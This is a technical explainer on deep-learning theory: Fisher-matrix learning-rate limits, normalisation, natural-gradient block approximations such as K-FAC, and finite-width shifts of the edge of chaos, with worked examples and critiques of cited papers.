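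These numbers depend on the loss scaling and the parameterisation. They assume the loss $\frac{1}{2T}\sum_t\lVert y(t)-f_\theta(t)\rVert^2$. Omitting the ½ doubles the gradient and halves the learning-rate limit. In the tangent-kernel parameterisation, the example's limit is about 1.4.

The number of inputs has little effect on the learning-rate limit, which would be 0.0029 in the example even with unlimited inputs. Overlap between inputs matters more. If every pair had a correlation of 0.4 instead of 0, $\lambda_{\max}$ would be about 1,200 and the limit would be 0.0017. For photographs, the recursions should therefore start from the measured average overlap.

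### Tests of the limit

Substituting the formula for $\lambda_{\max}$ gives a critical learning rate that needs no training run:

$$\eta_c = \frac{2(1+\mu)}{\alpha M\left(\frac{T-1}{T}\kappa_2+\frac1T\kappa_1\right)} .$$

The critical rate falls in proportion to $1/M$, and it also tends to fall with depth, because $\alpha$ is a sum over layers.

Karakida and colleagues tested this by training networks with many combinations of width and learning rate. The networks had four weight layers and ten outputs, with tanh, ReLU or linear units. In one set of runs, the inputs were 100 Gaussian samples, and a "teacher", a second random network with the same variances, generated the targets. After 100 steps with momentum 0.9, the networks above the predicted line had diverged, meaning that their loss exceeded 1,000. Some networks below the line also diverged, but the region where this happened shrank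 as the width grew.

The second set of experiments used 50,000 MNIST images, with mini-batches of 500 and one pass through the data. The predicted line again separated the diverging runs from the others well, and the results for CIFAR-10 were almost the same. The derivation does not guarantee this agreement, because it assumes full-batch gradients and a minimum with zero error.

The derivation also assumes that the weights at the minimum resemble a Gaussian draw. With a teacher network, one such minimum exists because the teacher's weights fit the data, but there is no reason to expect training to reach it. In the running example, the weight vector has length about 63, and two independent draws are about 90 apart. To first order, a weight change of length about 0.2 can alter the 100 outputs by 1 (root mean square) in almost any pattern. A wide network can therefore fit a small dataset without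 moving far from its starting weights, where $F$ is known. Karakida and colleagues suggest that this also explains their results on real images, although the argument is weaker there because 50,000 images with ten outputs impose far more constraints.

The formula is therefore a good way to choose the initial learning rate for a wide network trained with squared loss. It is less useful later in training if the curvature changes.

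A learning-rate limit is harder to set for cross-entropy loss, because the largest eigenvalue of the softmax Fisher matrix falls as the classifier becomes certain. In the two-output version of the running example, this eigenvalue starts at a little over 200, which suggests an initial limit of about 0.01, and the limit rises during training. Karakida and colleagues consider a single critical rate difficult to estimate for this loss.

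### Subtracting the mean output

A step along an output's mean gradient, the eigenvector behind its outlier, moves that output in the same direction for every input, so subtracting the output's average over the inputs cancels the effect. With $\bar f_k(t)=f_k(t)-\frac1T\sum_s f_k(s)$, the Fisher matrix becomes

$$\bar F = F-\sum_{k=1}^{C}\bar g_k\,\bar g_k^{\top}, \qquad \bar g_k=\frac1T\sum_t\nabla_\theta f_k(t).$$

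For a network with one output, subtracting the mean sets the dual matrix's leading eigenvalue to zero and leaves the other $T-1$ unchanged, to leading order. In the running example, this removes the eigenvalue of 709 and leaves 99 eigenvalues of about 23. These spread up to about 30, so the learning-rate limit rises from 0.0028 to about 0.07.

The network can no longer change its average output through its weights, so it needs a separate trainable constant for each output. The output's derivative with respect to this constant is 1 for every input, which adds an eigenvalue of 1. This eigenvalue is much smaller than the others, so training would correct an error in the average output more slowly than any other error. Initialising the constant to the average target avoids the problem.

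Removing the outliers does not always remove the dependence on width. For a fixed number of inputs, the remaining eigenvalues still grow in proportion to $M$. If $T$ instead grows in proportion to $M$, the earlier bound of order $\sqrt M$ applies. This bound is probably loose, because the simulations with $T=M$ showed no growth.

The proof of this bound depends on how quickly the gradient overlap $\sum_i\delta_i(s)\,\delta_i(t)$ approaches its infinite-width value. The bound holds as stated if the error falls like $M^{-1/2}$, the rate Karakida and colleagues measured in random networks. A slower rate would give a weaker bound, though still an improvement.

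They also trained ReLU networks with three weight layers on 1,000 Gaussian inputs, with $\sigma_w^2=4$ and $\sigma_b^2=1$. Without normalisation, the largest usable learning rate fell with width, as predicted. With mean subtraction, much larger rates worked, and the limit did not depend on width over the range they tried. This limit should start to fall again once the width is well above the 1,000 inputs, since the remaining eigenvalues are proportional to $M/T$.

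### Batch and layer normalisation

Batch normalisation of the output subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. Karakida and colleagues find that the division changes the eigenvalues only by a constant factor, so the benefit comes from the subtraction. In the running example, the output's variance over inputs is $2-0.99\approx1$, so the division would have almost no effect.

Normalising the hidden layers is much less effective. Suppose that every layer except the last has batch normalisation before a non-negative activation function such as the ReLU. The derivative with respect to an output weight is still an activation, and its average is still positive, so the output layer alone gives the bound

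$$\lambda_{\max}\;\ge\;\alpha_{L-1}M\left(\frac{T-1}{T}\,\hat q^{\,L-1}_{st}+\frac1T\,\hat q^{\,L-1}\right),$$

with the order parameters computed under normalisation. For the ReLU, $\hat q^{\,L-1}$ is ½ and $\hat q^{\,L-1}_{st}$ is about 0.16, so the bound is about 160 in the running example. The output layer contributes 499 without normalisation. Part of the reduction comes simply from the smaller signals, whose mean square is half as large, and the rest from their lower correlation.

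Placement changes this result. The output is linear in the last layer's activations, so subtracting each activation's mean also subtracts the mean output:

$$\sum_jW_j\big(h_j-\mathbb E[h_j]\big)=f-\mathbb E[f].$$

Batch normalisation after the last ReLU therefore removes the outliers, as output normalisation does. It does so for much the same reason that it balances a classifier's initial predictions.

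Karakida and colleagues prove that, with more than two outputs, layer normalisation in every layer, including the output, leaves $\lambda_{\max}$ of order $M$. Layer normalisation subtracts the average over the $C$ outputs for each input, but removing the outlier eigenvalues would require subtracting the average over inputs for each output. With two outputs, $F$ is zero because normalisation always turns the pair into $1$ and $-1$, so small weight changes don't affect the outputs.

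These results leave some of the practical success of batch normalisation unexplained. Most image networks use it in their hidden layers, where it permits larger learning rates, yet in theory the outlier remains when it is used there. The analysis covers a random network at its first training step and averages over the entire dataset. It also concerns growth with width, whereas batch normalisation in the hidden layers of a plain network makes gradients explode with depth. For a wide network trained with squared loss, subtracting the mean output is the simpler remedy for the outlier.

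### Natural gradient and damping

Natural gradient descent uses the step $-\eta F^{-1}\nabla_\theta\mathcal L$, where $\mathcal L$ is the loss. Near a zero-error minimum, the gradient is $F\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the displacement from the minimum. The step is therefore $-\eta\Delta$, which shrinks $\Delta$ by the same factor in every direction. The learning-rate limit becomes 2 at any width, or $2(1+\mu)$ with momentum coefficient $\mu$.

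But the $F$ of a large network has no inverse, because most of its eigenvalues are zero. The usual remedy is damping, which replaces $F$ with $F+\rho I$ for a small positive $\rho$. A step with $\eta=1$ then removes a fraction $\lambda/(\lambda+\rho)$ of the error along each eigenvector. In the running example, a step with $\rho=1$ removes 99.9 per cent of the error common to all outputs and 96 per cent of the differences between inputs. With $\rho=100$, it removes 88 and 19 per cent respectively. A very large $\rho$ gives ordinary gradient descent with learning rate $\eta/\rho$.

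Damping also prevents overly long steps. A step along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$ must have length $1/\sqrt\lambda$ to change the outputs by 1 (root mean square). For $\lambda=0.0001$, that length is 100, which is longer than the example's entire weight vector, and the linear approximation behind the method would fail at much shorter steps. Too much damping, though, makes training slow again along eigenvectors with small eigenvalues, so $\rho$ needs tuning.

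As $\rho$ tends to zero, the step for squared loss tends to

$$-\eta\,J(J^{\top}J)^{-1}(f-y),$$

if the gradients are linearly independent. This needs the inverse of only a $CT$-by-$CT$ matrix, which is 100 by 100 in the running example. For a large dataset that matrix is also too big, so practical methods keep only selected blocks of $F$.

### Blocks that link different units

Amari and colleagues argued that a wide random network justifies keeping only one block per unit, containing the entries for that unit's incoming weights. Take two weights in the same layer, one from unit $j$ into unit $i$ and one from $j'$ into $i'$. Their entry in $F$ is

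$$\mathbb E_x\left[\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{C}\delta_{k,i}\,\delta_{k,i'}\Big)h_j\,h_{j'}\right], \qquad \delta_{k,i}=\frac{\partial f_k}{\partial u_i}.$$

In the last hidden layer, $\delta_{k,i}$ is an output weight times a slope. When $i=i'$, the sum contains $C$ squared weights with mean $\sigma_w^2/M$. If $C$ is comparable to $M$, their total does not depend on width. When $i\ne i'$, the sum contains $C$ products of independent weights. These products have mean zero and mostly cancel, so their total is of order $1/\sqrt M$.

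The same calculation works one layer further back, because the sum over outputs reduces to the sum just computed, with small corrections. Amari and colleagues call this the domino lemma. For weights in different layers, the entry contains the derivative of one unit's activation with respect to another's, which is also of order $1/\sqrt M$. Every entry outside the unit blocks is therefore small in a wide network.

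The number of outputs matters more than the original paper suggests. The paper allows a single output, but then the sum has only one term, which is $W_i^2$ within a unit's block and $W_iW_{i'}$ outside it. These have the same typical size, so in the running example the entries that link different units are not small compared with those within a unit.

*Towards Quantifying the Hessian Structure of Neural Networks* (2025) finds the same dependence on the number of outputs in the Hessian. It studies linear models and networks with one hidden layer at random initialisation, as the number of inputs and their dimension grow together. The Hessian's off-diagonal blocks tend to zero as the number of classes grows, for both squared and cross-entropy loss. Adam-mini, an optimiser that exploits this block structure, uses half as much memory as Adam.

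*On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers* (2026) gives a calculation that suggests Hessian blocks between layers shrink during training in proportion to the remaining excess loss. This cannot be true of every network with squared loss. For example, the two-parameter network $f(x)=vwx$ fits the targets $y=2x$ exactly at $w=1$ and $v=2$, but the Hessian entry between its two layers is still 2.

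### Why small entries still matter

Amari and colleagues themselves warned against dropping the small entries when squaring or inverting $F$. They gave the example

$$G = I+\frac{1}{\sqrt M}B,$$

where $B$ is an $M$-by-$M$ matrix of standard Gaussian numbers. Squaring gives $G^2=I+2B/\sqrt M+B^2/M$. They argue that the last term has off-diagonal entries of order 1, which is a slip. Each entry of $B^2$ is a sum of $M$ products and has typical size $\sqrt M$, so dividing by $M$ leaves $1/\sqrt M$.

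The warning is still right, because many small entries can have a large combined effect. Let $B$ be symmetric, as a Fisher matrix is, and consider $I+B/(4\sqrt M)$. At $M=1000$, its off-diagonal entries typically have magnitude of only 0.008, but its eigenvalues range from about 0.5 to 1.5. Treating this matrix as the identity underestimates its inverse by a factor of about two in some directions.

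The error is much larger if the small entries tend to reinforce each other. In the running example, the second layer's block of $F$ has a largest eigenvalue of about 200. If we keep only the blocks for individual units, the largest eigenvalue falls to about 0.3 for a typical unit, so the entries that link units produce almost all of the layer's outlier.

Amari and colleagues nevertheless proposed using the unit blocks, because each one has a simple inverse if the unit's inputs are independent standard Gaussians. The block is then a multiple of the identity plus a correction that depends only on the unit's weight vector and bias. For a ReLU unit with zero bias, the part for its weights is exactly $\frac12I$, so inverting that part only doubles the gradient. This simple form depends on the inputs having mean zero, but real ReLU activations have a positive mean, which causes most of the uneven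 curvature. To satisfy the assumption, they suggested residual blocks that end in a fixed random matrix, which makes the next layer's inputs approximately Gaussian with mean zero.

### Why block approximations can still train quickly

An approximation to $F$ can have the wrong inverse and still change the outputs in the right way. Karakida and Osawa (2020), in *Understanding Approximate Fisher Information for Fast Convergence of Natural Gradient Descent*, showed this for wide networks with squared loss in the kernel regime. Let $G$ be the approximation and $e=f-y$ the errors on the training inputs. One step gives

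$$e_{t+1} = (I-\eta\,\bar\Theta)\,e_t, \qquad \bar\Theta = \frac1T\,J^{\top}G^{-1}J .$$

Ordinary gradient descent has $G=I$, and the uneven eigenvalues of $\bar\Theta$ slow it down. Exact natural gradient descent has $\bar\Theta=I$. Karakida and Osawa observed that any approximation with $\bar\Theta=aI$, for some constant $a$, trains as fast as the exact method once the learning rate is divided by $a$. They call $\bar\Theta=aI$ the isotropic condition. In the infinite-width limit, the learning rate $\eta=1/a$ removes all the training error in one step.

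Suppose $G$ keeps one block per layer, and let $J_l$ contain the rows of $J$ for layer $l$. This layer contributes $J_l^{\top}(J_lJ_l^{\top})^{+}J_l$ to $\bar\Theta$, where the plus sign denotes the pseudo-inverse, which inverts only the non-zero eigenvalues. This product is the identity whenever the layer's gradients for different inputs are linearly independent. Each layer can then correct every output by itself. When all $L$ layers do so at once, the total correction is $L$ times too large, and a learning rate of $1/L$ compensates for this.

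The two-parameter network is a small test because each layer has one weight. The weights start at $w=1$ and $v=2$, and the targets are $y=1.9x$. The exact step gives $w=0.96$ and $v=1.98$, whose product is 1.9008. Dropping the off-diagonal entries and using $\eta=\frac12$ gives $w=0.975$ and $v=1.95$, whose product is 1.9013. Both steps nearly fit the targets but end at different weights.

Karakida and Osawa checked the layer-wise result on 100 MNIST images of the digits 0 and 7, using ReLU networks with three weight layers of width 4,096. The training curves matched the theory closely. Even when its learning rate was not optimal, the method beat gradient descent run at the recommended rate of $1/\lambda_{\max}$.

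### Keeping more blocks can make things worse

A more detailed approximation also keeps the blocks between neighbouring layers, but its behaviour depends on depth. For a network with $L$ layers, let $\Sigma$ be the $L$-by-$L$ matrix with a 1 for every block kept and a 0 for every block dropped. Karakida and Osawa show that $\Sigma$ has no inverse when $L$ is 2, 5, 8 and so on. In their experiments, as the damping approached zero, training diverged with five layers but approached the predicted curve with four.

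Even at depths where $\Sigma$ is invertible, the step can leave some layers unchanged. It multiplies layer $l$'s update by entry $l$ of $\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf 1$, where $\mathbf 1$ is the vector of ones. For $L=3$, those entries are 0, 1 and 0, so the step updates only the middle layer. For $L=4$, it updates only the first and last layers. The paper describes $\Sigma$ as positive definite at these depths, but its own eigenvalue formula gives $-0.41$ for $L=3$. The resulting approximation to $F$ has negative eigenvalues, and moderate damping could cancel one of them and make the step very large. Keeping only the layer blocks is safer and takes less computation.

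### K-FAC and unit blocks

A layer's block is itself huge, with $10^{12}$ entries for each large layer of the running example. K-FAC, which Martens and Grosse introduced in 2015, makes it manageable. *On The Concurrence of Layer-wise Preconditioning Methods and Provable Feature Learning* (2025) describes it as a block-diagonal approximation that also factorises each block. The exact block is an average over inputs, and K-FAC replaces the average of a product with a product of averages:

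$$\mathbb E\big[\delta\delta^{\top}\otimes hh^{\top}\big]\;\approx\;\mathbb E\big[\delta\delta^{\top}\big]\otimes\mathbb E\big[hh^{\top}\big].$$

Here $\otimes$ is the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other. The inverse of a Kronecker product is the Kronecker product of the two inverses, so K-FAC never has to build the large block.

Karakida and Osawa proved that K-FAC meets the isotropic condition with $a=TL$. The extra factor of $T$ appears because K-FAC averages each factor over the inputs separately. The proof assumes one output and linearly independent inputs, which requires an input dimension of at least $T$. If the number of inputs exceeds the input dimension, the data must first go through the Forster transformation, which balances them across all directions. They left the case of several outputs open.

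The result for unit blocks is the most surprising, because they omit exactly the entries that Amari warned about. Under similar conditions, each hidden unit can correct the outputs for all the inputs on which it is active. The constant $a$ is therefore the number of hidden units active for an input, which is nearly the same for every input in a wide network. When the hidden layers have equal widths, $a$ is $M(L-1)$ for tanh and half that for the ReLU. In the running example, about 1,000 of the 2,000 hidden units are active for each input, and this number typically varies by about 2 per cent.

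| Part of $F$ kept | Stored entries in the running example | Learning rate for a one-step fit |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 4 trillion | 1 |
| Layer blocks | 2 trillion | 1/3 |
| Unit blocks | 2 billion | about 1/1000 |
| K-FAC factors | 5 million | 1/300 |
| Diagonal | 2 million | none |

The K-FAC learning rate follows the paper's scaling of the output layer's factor. The methods' learning rates differ so much that using one method's rate for another would make training diverge or run very slowly.

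The theorem for unit blocks has a gap in its treatment of damping. It sets $\rho=M^{-\varepsilon}$ with $\varepsilon<\frac1{12}$, so the damping is at least 0.56 at width 1,000. In the tangent-kernel parameters that the proof uses, one unit's block has eigenvalues of order $1/M$ at most, because a single unit has little effect on the output. Damping of 0.56 would be much larger than these eigenvalues and would make the method close to gradient descent. The isotropic condition holds when the damping is far below the eigenvalues, and Karakida and Osawa set $\rho=10^{-12}$ when they measured it. Their training runs on MNIST also matched the predicted curves for three activation functions, so the result probably holds for very small damping, but the published proof does not establish this.

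Keeping only the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix discards too much. In random ReLU networks with 80 Gaussian inputs, the eigenvalues of $\bar\Theta$ became equal at large widths when the approximation kept a block for each layer or each unit. With only the diagonal, they stayed unequal, though less so than with gradient descent. The same was true of the quasi-diagonal method, which adds a simple correction to the diagonal and which Amari and colleagues had hoped to justify.

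### From infinite width to language models

The approximations reach zero training error at different weights, so they can predict differently on new inputs. After training, the layer-block method's predictions are the average of those that each layer would give if trained alone. Karakida and Osawa calculated test accuracies for MNIST and CIFAR-10 with up to 10,000 training images, and found that the exact and approximate methods had comparable accuracy and none was consistently best.

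The proofs for K-FAC and unit blocks need each hidden layer to have at least about as many units as there are training inputs. Infinitely wide networks always meet this condition, but most datasets have far more inputs than a typical hidden layer has units. Layer blocks can work with narrower layers. If the running example had more than 1,000 inputs, its output layer could no longer correct every error alone, but each of the other two layers still could. The eigenvalues of $\bar\Theta$ would then lie between 2 and 3, which would hardly slow training.

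*Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (2026) likewise limits the equal-speed result to infinitely wide networks in the kernel regime. In deep linear networks, K-FAC gives the exact natural gradient up to a constant factor. For other deep networks, the paper treats K-FAC as a structured approximation without that guarantee.

Experiments on language models nevertheless suggest that layer blocks are enough. *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs* (Abreu, Kakade and colleagues, 2025) trained transformers of up to 150 million parameters using the full Gauss–Newton matrix, which equals $F$ for squared loss and for softmax classification. Training took 5.4 times fewer iterations than with SOAP and Muon, two strong optimisers that use curvature information that takes less computation to obtain. A version that used precise blocks within each layer and ignored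 those between layers did nearly as well.

This agrees with Karakida and Osawa's conclusion about layer blocks, in networks whose weights had moved far from a Gaussian draw and whose loss was not squared error. It does not confirm their explanation, which depends on the kernel regime. The comparison is also based on iterations rather than computing time, and a full Gauss–Newton step takes far more computation than a step of SOAP or Muon. Abreu and colleagues found a large gap between existing approximate methods and their precise layer-wise version, so better approximations within each layer should help more than adding the blocks between layers.

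## Correcting the predictions for finite width

Every formula so far treats a layer's averages as fixed. At finite width they fluctuate, and the resulting errors can build up from layer to layer. The size of these errors depends mainly on the ratio of depth to width, $L/M$. Hanin describes this ratio as a measure of effective depth and, for layers of unequal width, replaces it with the sum of $1/M_l$. The ratio is 0.003 in the running example. In a network with 100 layers of 64 units, it is above 1, and signals and gradients can differ greatly from the infinite-width predictions before training starts.

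### Typical and average networks

At infinite width, each layer multiplies the squared distance between two nearly identical inputs by $\chi_1$. At width $M$ the factor is

$$\frac{\sigma_w^2}{M}\sum_{j=1}^M\phi'(u_j)^2\,\eta_j^2,$$

where $\eta_j$ is the difference between unit $j$'s two pre-activations, scaled to variance 1. This factor changes with every draw of the weights. The logarithm of the distance is therefore a sum of random steps, one per layer, which makes it a random walk.

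The typical value of a product of random factors can be very different from its mean. Suppose each layer multiplies a distance by 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability. The average factor is 1, so the mean distance over many networks doesn't change with depth. But a typical network gets about equal numbers of the two factors, and each pair multiplies the distance by $1.1\times0.9=0.99$. After 100 layers the typical distance is only 0.61 of the original, while a few networks with unusually many factors of 1.1 keep the mean at its original value. Someone who trains a single network will probably get a typical one, so the typical distance matters more in practice.

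Caesar (2026), in *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks*, calculated the average step of this random walk, called its drift, and the variance that each layer adds:

$$\text{drift} = \ln\chi_1+\frac{a_1}{M}, \qquad \text{variance per layer} = \frac{b_1}{M}.$$

Let $P(q)=\int Dz\,\phi'(\sqrt q z)^2$, let $P_4$ be the same integral with a fourth power, and let primes on $P$ denote derivatives with respect to $q$. At $q=q^*$,

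$$a_1 = -\frac12\Big(\frac{3P_4}{P^2}-1\Big)+2q^*\frac{P'}{P}\,M\,\mathbb E[r^2]+\frac{P'}{P}\,M\,\mathbb E[x]+\frac12\Big(\frac{P''}{P}-\frac{P'^2}{P^2}\Big)M\,\mathbb E[x^2].$$

Here $x$ is the deviation of the signal size from $q^*$, and $r$ is the correlation between the signal and the difference. The three expectations are of order $1/M$, so $a_1$ does not depend on width.

The first term is the largest. Each $\phi'(u_j)^2\eta_j^2$ has mean $P$ and mean square $3P_4$, so their average over the layer has relative variance $(3P_4/P^2-1)/M$. On average, the logarithm of a fluctuating quantity is lower than the logarithm of its mean by about half the relative variance. For the ReLU only this term remains, and with $P=P_4=\frac12$ it gives $a_1=-\frac52$. A linear network has $a_1=-1$. For tanh at the edge of chaos with $\sigma_b^2=0.05$, the four terms add up to $-1.68$, and $b_1$ is 3.99.

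In simulations of tanh networks of width 64 and 256, the drift was within about 2 per cent of the formula's prediction. The formula failed at width 16 when the network was nearly linear. Its derivation assumes that signal sizes settle in far fewer layers than there are units in a layer, but in this case they take almost as many.

Even within a single network, the distance between two nearby inputs changes by different amounts for different pairs. Caesar sent 200 pairs of nearby inputs through each of 1,000 tanh networks with 200 layers of 64 units. Differences between networks accounted for about 40 per cent of the variance in the final log distance, and differences between pairs in the same network accounted for the rest. The distance shrank for 93 per cent of all pairs.

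### The shifted edge of chaos

On the infinite-width edge of chaos $\ln\chi_1$ is zero, so the drift is $a_1/M$. This is negative, and typical distances shrink. Keeping them constant requires $\ln\chi_1=-a_1/M$, which means a larger weight variance. At fixed bias variance the edge moves by

$$\Delta\sigma_w^2 \approx \frac{-a_1}{M\;\partial\ln\chi_1/\partial\sigma_w^2}.$$

For tanh with $\sigma_b^2=0.05$, this shift is $7.9/M$. It is several times larger than $a_1$ because raising $\sigma_w^2$ also enlarges the signals, which pushes tanh into its flat parts and cancels much of the increase in $\chi_1$.

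At width 64, the formula gives a shift of 0.12, from 1.76 to 1.88. The measured shift was 0.14, and Caesar attributes the difference to the next order in $1/M$. At widths of 256 and above, the formula agreed with simulation within statistical error. At width 1,000, the shift is 0.008, which is too small to matter in most networks.

The formula also fails near the zero-bias end of the edge, at $\sigma_w^2=1$. Because $\ln\chi_1$ is almost flat there, the edge moves much further, by an amount of order $1/\sqrt M$. At width 64 and zero bias, it moves from $\sigma_w^2=1$ to about 1.3.

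Gradients follow the same random walk. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of a late layer's pre-activations with respect to an early layer's. The forward pass multiplies a small difference between inputs by $J$, and the backward pass multiplies a gradient by $J^{\top}$. These matrices have the same singular values, so if the starting directions are random, the squared lengths change by factors with exactly the same distribution, at any width. This argument does not need the gradient-independence assumption.

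The effect on gradients is large in a deep, narrow network. For tanh networks of width 64, Caesar measured the ratio of the squared gradient 96 layers below the output to its value at the output. On the infinite-width edge, the median ratio was 0.08, with quartiles of 0.015 and 0.43, but the mean was 1.6. On the corrected edge, the median was 0.83. Replacing the random output gradient with the cross-entropy gradient for MNIST images gave nearly the same medians, 0.08 and 0.81.

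### Why calculations and simulations disagreed

Earlier studies reached conflicting conclusions about this shift. According to Caesar, Grosvenor and Jefferson (2022) and Terin (2026) expanded averages over networks in a series and found no change in the critical point at the order they considered. Several groups, including Ghavasieh and colleagues, ran simulations and found the transition at a larger $\sigma_w^2$, with a shift that shrank as width increased.

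Caesar's answer is that the calculations concern the mean and most of the simulations show typical networks. After many layers the log distance is roughly Gaussian, and the mean of a log-normal variable exceeds its median. The mean distance therefore grows at a rate of about

$$\ln\chi_1+\frac{a_1+\frac12b_1}{M}.$$

On the infinite-width edge with $\sigma_b^2=0.05$, the growth rate of the mean is $+0.32/M$ for tanh, while that of the typical distance is $-1.68/M$. The critical $\sigma_w^2$ is therefore slightly smaller than the infinite-width value for the mean, and larger than it for a typical network. The 0.32 estimate is rough because rare networks dominate the mean, but the measured growth rate of the mean was positive at every tested point of the tanh edge for widths of 64 and 256.

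The expansions showed no shift in the critical point, even for the mean, because at fixed depth the shift looks like a small correction to the averages. A shift of order $1/M$ multiplies the distance after $l$ layers by $e^{cl/M}\approx1+cl/M$, for some constant $c$. The displaced critical point appears only when we sum the terms of all orders, as in the random walk. Grosvenor and Jefferson had warned that their expansion breaks down at the critical point.

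Tamai and colleagues (2025) measured a mean over networks, yet found that $1-c$ fell faster than the infinite-width map predicts. Their inputs were not close together, and for such inputs the correlation map subtracts a term proportional to $(1-c)^2$ at each layer. Random variation raises the mean of $(1-c)^2$, so the mean of $1-c$ falls faster. Caesar's simulations show the same effect, with the typical value falling faster still. The distinction between typical and average networks is convincing, but the claim that "the mean moves the other way" applies only to very small distances.

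### An initialisation rule and its training tests

Caesar turned these results into an initialisation rule called Crinit. The edge of chaos is a curve, so the rule first has to choose a point on it. Larger signals make a tanh network more nonlinear, but they also drive pairs of inputs with different similarities towards the same final correlation. In simulations, information about the original similarity began to fall once the range of $1-c$ had shrunk by a factor of about $e$. Crinit chooses the largest $q^*$ within this limit, which is 0.31 for 32 hidden layers and 0.14 for 96. It then sets

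$$\sigma_w^2=\frac{e^{-a_1/M}}{P(q^*)}, \qquad \sigma_b^2=q^*-\sigma_w^2\int Dz\,\phi\big(\sqrt{q^*}z\big)^2 .$$

If this bias variance would be negative, the rule uses the zero-bias point of the corrected edge instead. It also gives the first layer smaller weights, so that the first hidden layer already has signal size $q^*$.

The main test used networks of width 64 without normalisation or residual connections, trained on MNIST for two passes through the data. Each accuracy below is a mean over 100 networks.

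| Nonlinearity and weights | Initialisation | 32 hidden layers | 96 hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| tanh, Gaussian | $\sigma_w^2=1$, no bias | 0.944 | 0.713 |
| tanh, Gaussian | Infinite-width edge at Crinit's chosen $q^*$ | 0.951 | 0.893 |
| tanh, Gaussian | Crinit | 0.952 | 0.903 |
| tanh, orthogonal | $\sigma_w^2=1$, no bias | 0.954 | 0.943 |
| tanh, orthogonal | Crinit | 0.958 | 0.955 |
| ReLU, Gaussian | $\sigma_w^2=2$, no bias | 0.910 | 0.491 |
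| Leaky ReLU, Gaussian | Crinit | 0.940 | 0.925 |

The last entry leaves out 21 networks that diverged. At a lower learning rate none diverged, and the mean was 0.911. A leaky ReLU has a small positive slope instead of zero slope for negative inputs, and Crinit adjusts that slope to the network's depth.

Crinit clearly beats the standard rules in deep networks, but little of the improvement comes from the finite-width correction. The rules in the second and third rows choose the signal size and the first layer in the same way, and the difference between their results at 96 layers is within the statistical error. In a larger comparison at 32 layers, with 1,000 networks for each rule, accuracy was the same with the correction and training took about 4 per cent fewer steps. At fixed signal size, the correction changes $\sigma_w^2$ by only 0.03 for 32 layers of width 64, much less than at fixed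 bias.

Applying the shift to $\sigma_w^2$ at fixed bias can even reduce accuracy. In a control experiment with 96 layers, accuracy fell from 0.892 to 0.879. The shift put the network on the corrected edge, but its signals were larger and it lost more information about how similar its inputs were.

Much of the remaining gain comes from the first layer. Under stochastic gradient descent, the size of a weight's update does not depend directly on the size of the weight, so smaller initial weights change proportionally faster. On Fashion-MNIST, Caesar compared Crinit with standard rules whose weight variance or slope had been tuned. Crinit was more accurate in eight of twelve comparisons and tied in four. With the standard first layer, it was more accurate in only two, tied in nine and less accurate in one.

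The tuning did give some indirect support for the shifted edge. For zero-bias tanh networks of width 64, the selected values of $\sigma_w^2$ were 1.19 and 1.41, on either side of the finite-width value of 1.31 and well above the infinite-width value of 1.

### Orthogonal weights

With orthogonal weights, only the nonlinearity makes distances fluctuate, so a linear network has no drift. The infinite-width edge of chaos stays the same. For tanh with $\sigma_b^2=0.05$, Caesar's theory gives $a_1=-0.51$, compared with $-1.68$ for Gaussian weights, and the measured shift of the edge was about four times smaller. Orthogonal weights can also bring deep tanh networks closer to dynamical isometry.

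The theory is less accurate here. Except in nearly linear networks, the measured drift was 13 to 18 per cent weaker than predicted, and the gap remains unexplained. The calculation treats each pre-activation as exactly Gaussian, which is only approximately true for orthogonal weights at finite width. Caesar suggests that this could explain part of the gap but did not calculate how much.

The training results still favour orthogonal weights. At 96 layers, switching from Gaussian to orthogonal weights with $\sigma_w^2=1$ raised accuracy from 0.713 to 0.943, a much larger gain than the finite-width correction produced.

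### Heavy-tailed outputs in ReLU networks

For a ReLU network with $\sigma_w^2=2$ and no biases, some finite-width effects have an exact formula. Given one layer's pre-activation variance $q$, the next layer's variance has mean $q$ and variance $5q^2/M$. Each hidden layer therefore multiplies the mean of $q^2$ by $1+5/M$ but leaves the mean of $q$ alone. The output is a mixture of Gaussians with these random variances, so for a fixed input its kurtosis over draws of the network is

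$$3\Big(1+\frac5M\Big)^{L-1}.$$

The running example has kurtosis 3.03, compared with 3 for a Gaussian. The kurtosis doubles after about 139 hidden layers at width 1,000 and after two at width 10.

Grzejdziak-Zdziarski, Tax and Loog (2026), in *The Vanishing Empirical Variance in Randomly Initialized Deep ReLU Networks*, derived a recursion that reduces to this formula for Gaussian weights. They proved that for any symmetric weight distribution with the standard variance and finite kurtosis, the output's kurtosis grows without limit as depth increases if the widths are bounded. The output variance over all networks stays constant, but rare networks with huge outputs account for more and more of it, while most networks have outputs near zero. They tested 10,000 ReLU networks of width 10 on the CIFAR-10 training images. After 80 layers, the output variance over the images was below 0.001 in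 at least 90 per cent of the networks.

Grzejdziak-Zdziarski and colleagues also found that networks with very high kurtosis could not be trained in 500 steps. They attribute this to vanishing outputs and gradients. Caesar's ReLU tests suggest another cause at moderate depth. Raising $\sigma_w^2$ from 2 to 2.08 kept the typical signal size constant in networks with 96 layers of 64 units, but accuracy stayed at about 0.48. This rescaling does not stop the correlations between inputs from rising towards 1. In much deeper or narrower networks, the signals may become small enough to cause numerical precision problems too.

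### The expansion in 1/M

Roberts, Yaida and Hanin developed a general method for such corrections in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021). They start from the infinite-width Gaussian distribution and add corrections in powers of $1/M$. The first correction depends on $v^l$, the variance over networks of a layer's shared pre-activation variance. It follows the recursion

$$v^{l+1} = \frac{\sigma_w^4}{M}\,\operatorname{Var}\!\big[\phi(\sqrt{q^l}z)^2\big]+s^2\,v^l+O(1/M^2),$$

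where $s$ is the slope of the variance map. (Hanin's primer prints $\sigma_w^2$ in the first term, but its own proof gives $\sigma_w^4$.) The first term is new randomness from the current layer, and the second is randomness passed on from earlier layers.

For the ReLU with $\sigma_w^2=2$, $s$ is 1 and $v$ grows by $5q^2/M$ per layer, which is the first-order version of the exact kurtosis formula. For tanh at the edge with $\sigma_b^2=0.05$, $s$ is about 0.5, so $v$ levels off after a few layers. Signal sizes in this network stay close to their predicted values at any depth, but distances and gradients keep drifting, and a plot of activation sizes alone would not show this drift.

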